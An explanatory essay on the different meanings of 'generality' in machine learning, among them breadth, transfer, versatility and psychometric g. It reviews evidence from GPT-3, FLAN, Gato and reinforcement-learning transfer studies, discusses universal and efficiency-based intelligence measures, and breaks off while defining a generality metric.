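# What "generality" means in machine learning, and whether it supports claims about general intelligence in humans and animals

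## Five meanings of "generality" and the argument that joins them

In machine learning, generality is the degree to which one system succeeds at many different tasks, or at problems unlike the ones it learned from. Psychologists use "general intelligence" for a pattern in people's test scores. Some writers on evolution and AI use the same phrase for the human ability to master things our ancestors never had to do, such as algebra or flight. Today's AI systems are clearly general in at least one machine-learning sense, and people often infer from this that they have, or will soon have, whatever made humans so powerful. Whether that inference works depends on what "general" means at each step.

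### Models, tasks and scores

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual kind, a neural network. It consists of layers of simple connected units that pass information forward, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. Training sets the weights. Developers feed the model examples, and an algorithm checks its output and adjusts the weights a little to reduce any error. For a language model, the examples are text and the output is a prediction of what comes next. This first stage, called pre-training, runs for weeks or months over billions or trillions of examples. Developers then train the model further on narrower material.

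A task is a defined problem with a way of scoring success, such as translating a sentence or winning a game of Go. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how researchers build and use datasets, notes that a task has two definitions. One is a description of the problem, such as turning a recording of speech into a transcript. The other is a particular collection of recordings paired with their correct transcripts. People usually draw conclusions about the problem as described from scores on that one collection.

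*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets plus a metric (a rule that summarizes the results as a single number), which a research community has adopted for comparing methods. The paper also borrows a term from psychology, construct validity, for whether a test measures the ability that people say it measures. For example, a spelling test given in a noisy room may measure hearing rather than spelling.

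Two sets of scores correlate positively if people who do better than average on one tend to do better than average on the other. To calculate the correlation, we measure how far each person's score on each test is above or below the group average, in units of the group's typical spread on that test. We then multiply each person's two distances and average the products over everyone. The result lies between −1 and +1, and zero means that neither score helps to predict the other along a straight line. A correlation can be calculated only for a group. It also doesn't measure how well anyone did, because subtracting twenty points from every score on both tests leaves it unchanged.

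### How one model came to do many tasks

Until about 2020, developers usually pre-trained a language model on a large body of text and then trained it further on examples of the one task they cared about, a step known as fine-tuning. Each new task required another round of fine-tuning, with thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020).

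Their paper introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion adjustable numbers, called weights. The team used it without fine-tuning, so the weights never changed. They wrote the task into the model's input as text, giving an instruction, often some worked examples (typically 10 to 100), and then the case to solve. GPT-3 answered by continuing the text. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it got 64.3% right from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one worked example and 71.2% with many. The last figure was the best reported at the time for a model answering without looking anything up, including fine-tuned models. GPT-3 struggled on some other tests, including a hard one about whether one sentence follows from another.

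GPT-3 used the same weights for trivia, translation, arithmetic and unscrambling words, and the user chose the task by typing. The large systems now in public use also work this way, with much more training on top. Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the worked examples or recognises one already seen in training, and either would produce the same scores.

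### Five things "general" can mean

The narrowest meaning is success on new items of the same task. Machine-learning researchers call this generalisation, and *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) places it at the core of statistical AI. A model generalises if it predicts accurately on data it did not see in training. The classical theory assumes that the new items resemble the training data (they are "in distribution"). Under that assumption, mathematicians can prove that a suitable learning method will probably reach a low error rate. There is no guarantee in the general case for items that differ from the training data ("out of distribution").

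Rewording a question is an easy way to test for this. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) gave two small language models multiple-choice science questions from a public benchmark, first as published and then paraphrased. Accuracy fell on the paraphrases, which suggests that part of the original score came from familiarity with the wording. The evidence is modest, because the models were small and some of the fall could come from clumsy rewording by the language model that wrote the paraphrases. But it does show what a failure in this sense looks like. A system can succeed in this sense and still do only one thing, as a spam filter does when it catches next year's spam.

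Transfer is the gain or loss on one task that comes from having learned another. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tests more than 20 models that did impressively on recent mathematics benchmarks, to see whether their improvement in mathematics also made them better at other tasks, such as coding, planning and following instructions. It uses an index that is positive if the gain carries over and negative if performance elsewhere gets worse. The gain carried over in some models but not in others that were also strong at mathematics.

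Breadth is how many different tasks one system does well, whatever the cause. People mostly mean breadth when they call a chatbot general. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by late 2025 leading models scored over 90% on undergraduate-level examinations in subjects from chemistry to law and over 80% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but still failed at some basic tasks. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines a model's generality as its expected score over tasks drawn from some environment, and a footnote distinguishes this from generalisation in the learning-theory sense. Breadth also comes in degrees, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a five-level scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel whose top level covers the entire suite of human cognitive tasks.

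The definition of breadth does not require transfer. A system of forty specialised programs behind one text box, with a switch that sends each request to the right program, would be broad even if no program ever gained anything from another.

The fourth meaning comes from psychology. People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on arithmetic and visual puzzles, and psychologists summarise these positive correlations with one statistical variable, the general factor, or *g*. Because *g* is derived from correlations across people, it describes differences within a population. Testing one model can therefore measure its breadth but cannot yield a general factor.

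Finally, versatility is the ability to learn and solve problems in fields for which a system was neither evolved nor specifically trained. The entry *general intelligence* in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, illustrates it by comparing animals with humans. Bees build hives by instinct and beavers build dams, while a human can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. The entry also warns against equating this ability with human-level performance; a mind could be versatile and still weaker than a human one.

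Researchers often mix these meanings, even in formal writing. Brown and colleagues wanted language systems to have the "same fluidity and generality" that people show when switching between tasks, which made a human trait the target for a machine's breadth. According to Raji and colleagues, researchers usually use "generality" to mean competence across a wide range of tasks and settings, which they hope will mirror the adaptive abilities that people seem to have. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into four families, based on breadth, transfer, a list of capabilities and a unifying mechanism, and finds that nobody has integrated them. Biologists have the same problem. In *Domains of generality*, a commentary on a proposal about how general intelligence evolved, Buskell (2017) argues that the proposal characterises general intelligence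 in several ways that are not equivalent.

### The four-step argument

Put end to end, the meanings form an argument. Few people state it in full, but a good deal of writing about AI leans on it:

1. One model scores well on many different tasks.
2. It does so through one capacity, which will carry over to tasks that nobody has tried yet.
3. That capacity is of the same kind as general intelligence in humans or animals.
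4. So what general intelligence did for humans can be expected of the model.

In a hypothetical case, a company tests a new model on forty tasks, including tax questions, chemistry problems, translation and debugging, and it beats the average professional on all of them. At the launch, an executive says the company has built a general system. She adds that general intelligence took our species from stone tools to the Moon in a very short time by evolutionary standards, so a general system will advance science in the same way, only faster.

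The executive's argument sounds like a syllogism only because it uses the word "general" in two senses. With each sense written out, it becomes: "The company has built a system that does well on forty tasks. The ability to master fields for which evolution never prepared us took our species to the Moon. A system that does well on forty tasks will therefore do the same for science." The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first sentence is about breadth and the second is about versatility. The executive went from step 1 to step 4 without asserting steps 2 and 3, so nobody in the audience had a chance to ask for her evidence for them.

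Her conclusion may still be true, even though her argument for it is flawed because it changes the meaning of "generality" partway through. Her model might have one capacity behind its forty scores, and that capacity might resemble ours. But these are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Even step 1, which looks like a plain report of results, can go wrong. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a high benchmark score can be read as a sign of wider generalisation only if the model did not train on the benchmark's data and has learned the concepts the benchmark is about. Outsiders often cannot check the first condition because they do not know what was in the training data. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) adds that a score means little unless it predicts performance on related real-world tasks, and contends that it rarely does.

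Step 2 moves from a list of scores to an explanation of them. Dhar and colleagues call the list "generality" and the explanation "realism". Realism in their sense supposes that the model contains a hidden quantity, which each task converts into a score in its own way. One can accept the scores but doubt the hidden quantity, as they do.

The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a page titled *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, which compares two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes from her house to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Both can make those three trips, Alice perhaps faster, but only Beth can plan a route to somewhere new. Testing them on more trips to the same three places would never reveal this difference. Similarly, a higher score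 on familiar benchmarks is weak evidence for step 2, and success on tasks chosen to be unlike those benchmarks would be much stronger evidence. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) reports that scores on narrow benchmarks often do predict scores on similar test sets for the same task, but expresses doubt that such benchmarks can characterise anything broader, even in combination.

Step 3 compares the model's capacity, supposing it has one, with ours. Yudkowsky's 2017 LessWrong wiki entry, *Artificial General Intelligence*, defines AGI as a machine with some form of the more widely applicable intelligence that sets humans apart from chimpanzees. That definition is legitimate, but anyone who adopts it and then calls a model an AGI because of its benchmark scores has assumed step 3 without giving evidence for it. Human tests do not settle the comparison by themselves either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel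 (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept that success on IQ-test puzzles may go along with a wider set of abilities in humans, but deny that the same score shows those abilities in a machine. The lack of a standard measure of generality makes the comparison harder still. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book firmly holds that general intelligence is a meaningful concept, but concedes that there is no mature formal theory of generality.

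Step 4 is a prediction about effects, and it depends on facts about human history as well as machines. People reached the Moon using their hands, language, large organisations and knowledge that earlier generations had written down. How much of that achievement was due to a mental capacity each person has, and how much to these other factors, is an empirical question. Whether a model would have equivalents of those factors, or could do without them, is also an empirical question.

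## Generality as transfer from one task to another

Step 2 of the four-step argument is the assumption that a model has one capacity, which will carry over to tasks nobody has tried yet. Transfer is the most direct evidence we could have for this assumption. We measure transfer from task A to task B as the score on B after training on A minus the score on B without that training.

Suppose a language model solves 40% of a set of coding problems and correctly follows 70% of a set of written instructions. Its developers train it further, only on mathematics, and repeat both tests. It now solves 46% of the coding problems and follows 65% of the instructions. Transfer from mathematics is the change in each score, which is +6 points for coding and −5 points for instructions. The 5-point loss is negative transfer, which researchers also call forgetting when training removes an ability the model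 already had.

"Without training on A" is ambiguous, though. The developers could take a fresh copy of the original model, train it for just as long on everyday chat, and find that it also solves 46% of the coding problems. Compared with the original model, mathematics added 6 points. Compared with the chat-trained copy, it added nothing. Both numbers are useful, but only the comparison with the chat-trained copy bears on whether anything specific to mathematics carried over. (Psychologists face the same problem when they ask whether chess lessons make children better at mathematics.)

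### How shared weights produce transfer

Transfer can happen in a neural network because different tasks use the same weights. Training on one task changes those weights, which changes the output on a second task even if the training data contained no examples of that second task.

For a single small step of training, we can calculate the effect. For each weight, we work out how fast the error on a task rises as that weight increases. The list of these rates is called the gradient. A training step moves every weight a little way in the direction that reduces the error, in proportion to its rate. To a good approximation, one step of training on A changes the error on B by

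−η (g_A · g_B)

Here η is the step size, g_A and g_B are the two gradients, and the dot means that we multiply the two rates for each weight and add the results. In a network with only two weights, if g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (2, −1), the product is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5, so a step of size 0.01 on task A lowers the error on B by 0.05. If g_B were (−2, 1), the product would be −5 and the same step would raise the error on B by 0.05. If the tasks share no weights, the product is zero and nothing transfers, as with forty separate programs that users reach through one text box.

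In *Multitask Learning* (1997), Rich Caruana deliberately used transfer between tasks by training a small network on several related tasks at once. The tasks shared a hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output), but each had its own output. In one experiment, the main task was to steer a simulated vehicle from an image of the road, and the extra tasks included locating the road's edges and centre line. The extra outputs were not needed after training, but training them led the hidden layer to pick out the centre line, which the steering output could then use too.

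Dhar and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect such gains. A learner's error on its training examples can differ from its true error across a whole environment of tasks. They argue that training on n tasks shrinks the theoretical limit on this gap by a factor of about √n, so going from 4 tasks to 16 would halve the limit. However, the theorem assumes that all the tasks come from one distribution, so it gives no guarantee for other kinds of task. Ilievski and colleagues consider the mathematics of adapting a model to a new context much less developed than the mathematics of learning a pattern from examples.

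### Pre-training and instruction tuning

Caruana's network learned its tasks together, whereas pre-training followed by fine-tuning teaches them in sequence, using the weights learned on one task as the starting point for the next. Researchers used this method for image recognition for years before they used it for language. BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, learned to fill in missing words in a large body of text. For each task, developers then added a small output layer and fine-tuned the network. Transfer here means the fine-tuned network's advantage over one that starts the same task from random weights, and for language tasks this advantage was large.

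GPT-3 needed no fine-tuning, but it often did poorly without worked examples. In 2021 two groups tried to fix this with instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning one model on many tasks at once, each phrased as a request in ordinary language.

For FLAN, Google researchers took a model with 137 billion weights and sorted more than 60 datasets into groups such as translation and reading comprehension. To test the model on one group, they left that whole group out of the tuning. The tuned model beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither was given worked examples. T0, from a large collaboration organised by the company Hugging Face, had only 11 billion weights but matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from task types left out of its tuning. Dhar and colleagues place T0 and FLAN-T5, a later relative of FLAN, among the models whose developers explicitly aimed at generalisation across tasks.

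I would not want to read too much into comparisons with GPT-3, a different model with different pre-training.

The cleaner comparison is between FLAN and the same model without instruction tuning. The tuned model usually did much better on the task types left out of the tuning, but in versions with 8 billion weights or fewer, instruction tuning lowered the scores on those tasks. The Google team suspected that the tuning tasks used up the capacity of the smaller networks. The task types were left out only of the tuning, and the pre-training text came largely from the web, which contains plenty of translations and reading exercises.

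### A general algorithm is different from a general model

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and beat the strongest existing program in each. It began with the rules and a neural network with random weights. The network took in a position and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. A search procedure used these outputs to look ahead and choose a move. AlphaZero played against itself, and training adjusted the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the final results of the games.

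DeepMind trained AlphaZero separately on chess, shogi and Go, which produced three networks. The chess network couldn't play Go, and the Go network used nothing the chess network had learned. AlphaZero is therefore a general algorithm, but its success at three games involved no transfer between them. A language model does all its tasks with one set of weights, so transfer between tasks is possible, but experiments are needed to show whether it occurs.

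*A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes Gato, DeepMind's attempt to extend the same arrangement beyond language. One network with about 1.2 billion weights covered 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, holding conversations and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. The team converted all the data into one kind of sequence by splitting text into word fragments and images into small square patches, and by coding joint angles and button presses as whole numbers. Gato learned to predict the next action or piece of text, mostly from recordings of specialist programs that did the tasks well. It reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 tasks.

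That result shows breadth. To look for transfer, the team held back four control tasks and pre-trained different versions of the network on all the remaining data, on data from the same domain as the held-back task, or on text and images alone. Another version had no pre-training. They then fine-tuned each version on demonstrations of the held-back task.

On two of the tasks, balancing a pole and a simulated robot assembly job, pre-training on all the data worked best, and pre-training on data from the same domain came second. Pre-training on only text and images made no difference to the pole task and hurt performance on the assembly task. On the third task, collecting apples in a three-dimensional maze, pre-training on data from the same domain brought the network close to the maximum reward, and adding the other domains produced no visible improvement. On the fourth, Atari boxing, the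 network with no pre-training did best. The team guessed that boxing looks too different from everything else in the data.

So most of the improvement came from related data, and unrelated data helped a little in two of the four tasks. Four tasks are a small sample, and the version pre-trained on everything also saw more data in total. Training on many kinds of task may also have lowered performance on some of them. Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games, while a version trained on Atari alone did so in 44. The team thought a larger network might close that gap, but they had kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time.

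### Does reinforcement learning on mathematics help elsewhere?

The most active recent work on transfer concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Mathematics and code suit this method because their answers are easy to check. If practice at mathematics also made a model better at law or planning, that would be good evidence for step 2.

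*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* reports one of the more encouraging results on transfer. The researchers started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a pre-trained Alibaba model with 14 billion weights. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and fine-tuned other copies to imitate solutions written by a larger model. The reinforcement-learning copy rose from 29.7% to 40.6% on a programming test and from 42.6% to 57.7% on graduate-level science questions, and stayed at about 70% on following instructions. The imitation copies fell to about 42% on following instructions.

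The paper's transferability index compares relative gains, meaning the gain on each test divided by the starting score. The index is the average relative gain outside mathematics divided by the average relative gain in mathematics, multiplied by 100. The reinforcement-learning copy scored +79.6 on other reasoning tasks, so its average relative gain on those tasks was about four-fifths of its average relative gain in mathematics.

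Most of that figure comes from ACPBench, a planning test on which the model went from 10.7% to 65.4%. That relative gain of 511% makes up nearly nine-tenths of the total across the four tests in the group. But in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the same untrained model scored 54.3% on ACPBench. With that starting score, the index would fall from about 80 to about 14. Scores for a model fresh from pre-training can depend heavily on how testers prompt it and read its answers, so the 10.7% may have had little to do with planning. The gains in programming and science don't have this problem.

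Cheng, Huang and colleagues also trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base again and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems from the earlier study. The scores below are percentages before and after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
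| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

The same training changed the two models' scores in opposite directions on science, planning, common sense and tool use. The comparison is imperfect because Gemma had already been instruction-tuned and gained little in mathematics, so it had less to transfer. But the two studies disagree even about Qwen, whose instruction-following score rose by 0.8 points in the first and fell by 6.6 in the second, although both started with the same model and took problems from the same source. Any single figure for "transfer from mathematics" therefore needs to be reported with the model, test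 and training run it came from.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time. Mathematics, code and science scores improved after training on other subjects. Scores on logic puzzles, on predicting what a program will do and on questions about tables improved mainly after training on those same tasks. Replacing a mixed set of mathematics problems with a harder selection raised the 7-billion-weight model's score on a competition exam from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered its score on HumanEval, an easy programming test, from 82.3% to 73.1%.

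Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, looked at more distant subjects, including medicine, law and finance. They compared 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 points elsewhere. But 8 of the 18 got worse even in the subjects they had trained on, and the changes elsewhere ranged from −28 to +24 points.

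Their own training runs are more informative. They trained separate copies of one small model on 40,000 problems in mathematics, in code, or in subjects that rely on knowledge. The mathematics copy improved at mathematics and code but got worse at the medical, legal and financial tests. Across all the tests outside mathematics, it lost 1.8 points overall, whereas the same procedure with a different starting model produced a gain of 1.4 points. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also finds that gains outside mathematics are limited, although reinforcement learning harms performance there less than imitation does.

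### Is it the mathematics that transfers?

All of these studies compare a trained model with the same model before training. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) also compared it with a copy trained on a different kind of prompt. They trained some copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems and others on everyday chat, using 5,000 prompts for each copy. Chat has no correct answers to check, so a separate reward model, trained on human preferences, scored the chat replies.

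The most useful pair of runs used that reward model for both mathematics and chat prompts, so that only the subject differed. On HumanEval, the untrained model scored 58.5%, the copy trained on mathematics 81.1%, and the copy trained on chat 82.3%. Transfer from mathematics to programming was therefore +22.6 points relative to the untrained model, but −1.2 relative to the chat copy. On a second programming test, the mathematics copy scored 1.2 points higher than the chat copy. Training on chat also improved mathematics about as much as training on mathematics did, raising the MATH500 score from 71.6% to 79.2%, compared with 78.8% for the mathematics copy.

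Both copies improved mostly by making fewer errors in reasoning, not by learning to present their answers properly. Yin and colleagues checked this on MATH500 and found that the untrained model had lost only 1.8% of the questions to bad formatting. So the gains look real, but they don't seem to depend on practising mathematics. This may also explain an odd result in Hu and colleagues' survey, where models trained on knowledge-heavy subjects gained 21 points on mathematics tests. Hu and colleagues suggest that such subjects contain the components of mathematical reasoning, but it seems at least as likely that these models would have improved at mathematics under almost any sensible training.

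"Sensible" matters here, because *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes training on artificial logic problems that didn't always transfer. Reinforcement learning improved performance on other tasks when it rewarded correct answers, but not when the rewards were unrelated to correctness. Training the model to imitate correct proofs didn't help on other tasks either, even though the imitating model did better on the logic problems themselves (97.3% against 90.3%). Yin and colleagues suspect that their own reward model partly tracks correctness. If so, both studies would fit the explanation that the model needs feedback on the quality of its reasoning, and that the subject it trains on matters less.

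Cheng, Huang and colleagues propose a mechanism. In their account, a model first picks a strategy for a problem, such as exhaustive search or algebra, and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning mostly changes how often the model picks each strategy. For one training problem x and a new problem x′, their equation reduces to

new probability of a strategy on x′ ∝ old probability on x′ × (new probability on x ÷ old probability on x)^c

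where c measures how similar the two problems look to the model. Suppose the model starts by choosing search and algebra equally often on both problems. Training on x raises algebra to 80% and lowers search to 20%. If c is 0.5, algebra rises to about 67% on the new problem and search falls to about 33%. If algebra is what the new problem needs, that's positive transfer. If it needs search, the model has become worse at it, through exactly the same process.

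The equation makes simplifying assumptions, such as a fixed set of strategies, but the Qwen model's written solutions provide some support for it. Over 16 attempts per question, the average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. About 13% of the solutions after training used a strategy absent from the 16 attempts at that question before training. The model may have learned something new, or 16 attempts may have been too few to show what it could already do.

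Giving the model many more attempts helps separate those possibilities. On a 2024 competition exam, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the share of problems that Qwen solved at the first attempt from 16% to 33%. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model solved 90% of them at least once and the trained model 83%. Training made good solutions more frequent without widening the set of problems the model could solve. On BoxNet, a planning task outside mathematics, the trained model solved more problems than the original both at the first attempt (10% against 4%) and within 1,024 attempts (51% against 34%). The BoxNet result is the better candidate for an ability that spread beyond mathematics, though the team points out that making very rare strategies more common could produce the same numbers.

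### When the training data are secret

Suppose a company announces that its new model, after heavy training on mathematics, has also become much better at reading contracts. To measure the transfer, an outsider would need the score of the same model trained without the mathematics, and would need to know that the company hadn't added contracts to the training data at the same time. Companies rarely publish either. If the data did include contracts, the apparent transfer may be the result of training on them directly. Undisclosed training on contracts can also hide real transfer, because a model that has already learned from contracts has less room to improve from the mathematics.

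Hu and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by including only models whose developers had disclosed the data used for reinforcement learning, but the problem remains for pre-training data. Cheng, Hao and colleagues think mathematics, code and science benefit from training on other subjects because they made up so much of the Qwen models' pre-training data, but they could not inspect that data to test the hypothesis. While cleaning their own data, they found some problems on which a weaker model agreed with the official answer more often than a stronger model did, and the official answer often seemed to be wrong. They suspect that the weaker model's earlier training had included those problems, along with the mistakes.

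They also cite experiments in which Qwen models improved at mathematics after random or deliberately incorrect rewards, while other families of models improved much less. Most of the controlled experiments above used Qwen, which is a reason for caution about the whole literature. A developer with full access could settle many of these questions by training the same model twice, once with the mathematics and once with an equal amount of other material, and testing both versions on tasks written after the training data were collected.

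## Generality as breadth, and how to measure it in a single system

To measure transfer, we have to know how a model was trained. Breadth is easier to measure, because anyone who can use a system can give it many different tasks and record how well it does. Combining those results into one number is harder. Suppose a system translates perfectly but can't play Go at all. It scores 90% on a test with nine translation tasks and one game of Go, but 10% on a test with one translation task and nine games of Go. A measure of breadth therefore needs a defensible rule for choosing tasks and deciding how much each one counts.

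### An average over every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed the most ambitious rule, which is to include every environment that a computer could simulate. They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent π is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. An environment μ is a program, possibly with some randomness, that returns a new observation and reward after each action. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

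Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in or what the rules are, so it has to learn them from the rewards. The measure is therefore more demanding than a list of test scores, and it partly captures the ability to learn.

The weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with each extra bit of description. If a coin-guessing game takes 10 bits to describe and a card game takes 30, the coin game counts about a million times as much. A perfect score on the card game then adds about as much to the total as an improvement of one millionth on the coin game.

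Under these weights, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats that action. They welcome this result because, if the rules of chess changed slightly, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

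Legg and Hutter are much less sure where humans would rank. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score about as well. So the broadest measure anyone has proposed doesn't guarantee humans a high score, even though step 3 of the four-step argument takes human general intelligence as its model.

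Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 next. We regard 10 as the intelligent answer, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that rewards agents, on average, for reasoning this way. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This combination seems reasonable. We can prefer simple hypotheses when making predictions and still doubt that a measure of breadth should give medicine almost no weight because a hospital takes a long program to describe.

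Another technical problem is that the weights depend on program length, which varies with the programming language, or in Legg and Hutter's terms the "reference machine". Suppose agent X collects the full reward in a maze and nothing in a card game, and agent Y does the opposite. On a machine where the maze takes 3 bits and the card game 6, the weights are 1/8 and 1/64, so X scores higher. On a machine with a built-in instruction for dealing cards, the lengths could be reversed, and Y would count as the more intelligent agent.

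Legg and Hutter knew that their measure depended on the choice of reference machine, but they expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the machine. They also showed that an unlucky choice of machine can make AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score by definition, behave very badly.

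*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that attempts to fix this by defining a "natural" machine only move the arbitrary choice somewhere else, for example to a second machine against which we judge whether the first is simple. According to the same paper, the problem is worse for agents than for prediction. Using a different machine to predict a sequence changes the number of errors by at most a constant, however long the sequence, but no such guarantee is possible for AIXI.

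Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a prototype test that samples random programs and runs agents on them. It gives usable scores for simple learning agents, but the scores depend on the programming language they chose. A language model's average score on published benchmarks isn't an estimate of Υ, because people chose those tasks for their interest or usefulness rather than drawing them at random from all possible programs.

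### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objects to measuring intelligence by performance. He argues that developers can make a system as skilled as they like at a given task, either by building in the solution or by supplying unlimited training data. If one program reaches a certain standard at a new board game after 20 games and another needs 20 million, most of us would call the first more intelligent, even though their final scores are equal.

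Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across some range of tasks. For each task, leaving out some weights and averages, his formula amounts to

skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples don't provide. Priors are the useful information the system had at the start, and experience is the useful information it took in while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.1 and the second needs 0.9. Dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 for the first and 0.5 ÷ 1.0 = 0.5 for the second. The first system is five times as efficient, even though both have the same final score.

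Chollet restricts the range to tasks of a kind that people can do, instead of averaging over all computable environments. This avoids the strange weights, but it also means his measure isn't universal. His quantities also depend on the length of shortest programs, so they are no easier to calculate exactly than Υ.

Practical tests in this tradition count simpler things, such as actions or money, which are not quite what Chollet's formula divides by. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a set of small interactive environments and scores a system by how many actions it needs, compared with people, to solve each one on first contact. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of an earlier family of puzzles that Chollet designed, finds systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differs by a factor of more than a thousand. The survey measures efficiency by comparing accuracy with running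 cost, but a system can be cheap to run because its developers spent heavily on training it.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, favors the definition but questions whether efficient learning covers everything we mean by intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical concern that the definition in use has become tied to one class of abstract puzzle, so a high score may show little more than an aptitude for those puzzles. It also notes that a system can know more than an educated adult in many subjects and still do very badly on unfamiliar reasoning problems.

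That combination is why the choice of definition matters for the four-step argument. Chollet's quantity is closer to versatility than to breadth. A model could pass exams in forty subjects and still have learned each one inefficiently, because it had seen an enormous amount of material on each. Outsiders can't check this without knowing what was in the training data, and the same secrecy keeps them from identifying transfer.

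### Capability and generality as two features of one curve

Neither approach makes much use of differences in task difficulty. Complexity isn't a substitute for difficulty, because a very complex task can be easy. Legg and Hutter themselves describe an intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

Hernández-Orallo (2018) shows in the technical report *I.G.* that we can't use the variance of an agent's scores to measure its generality unless the tasks are equally hard. Suppose two agents average 80% over five tasks. One scores between 75% and 85% on all of them, while the other scores 100% on four and zero on the fifth. The first agent's even scores make it look more general. But every agent with limited resources must fail at some point, so if the fifth task is far harder than the others, the second agent's scores are what we would expect of a perfectly general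 agent of modest ability.

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, developed this into a measure that applies to a single person, animal or program. They start by giving each task a difficulty h, such as the number of items to remember. The agent characteristic curve, ψ(h), is the agent's success rate on tasks of difficulty h. Three quantities summarise it:

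- Capability is the area under the curve, Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.
- Spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh. M counts each success in proportion to its difficulty.
- Generality is 1/S.

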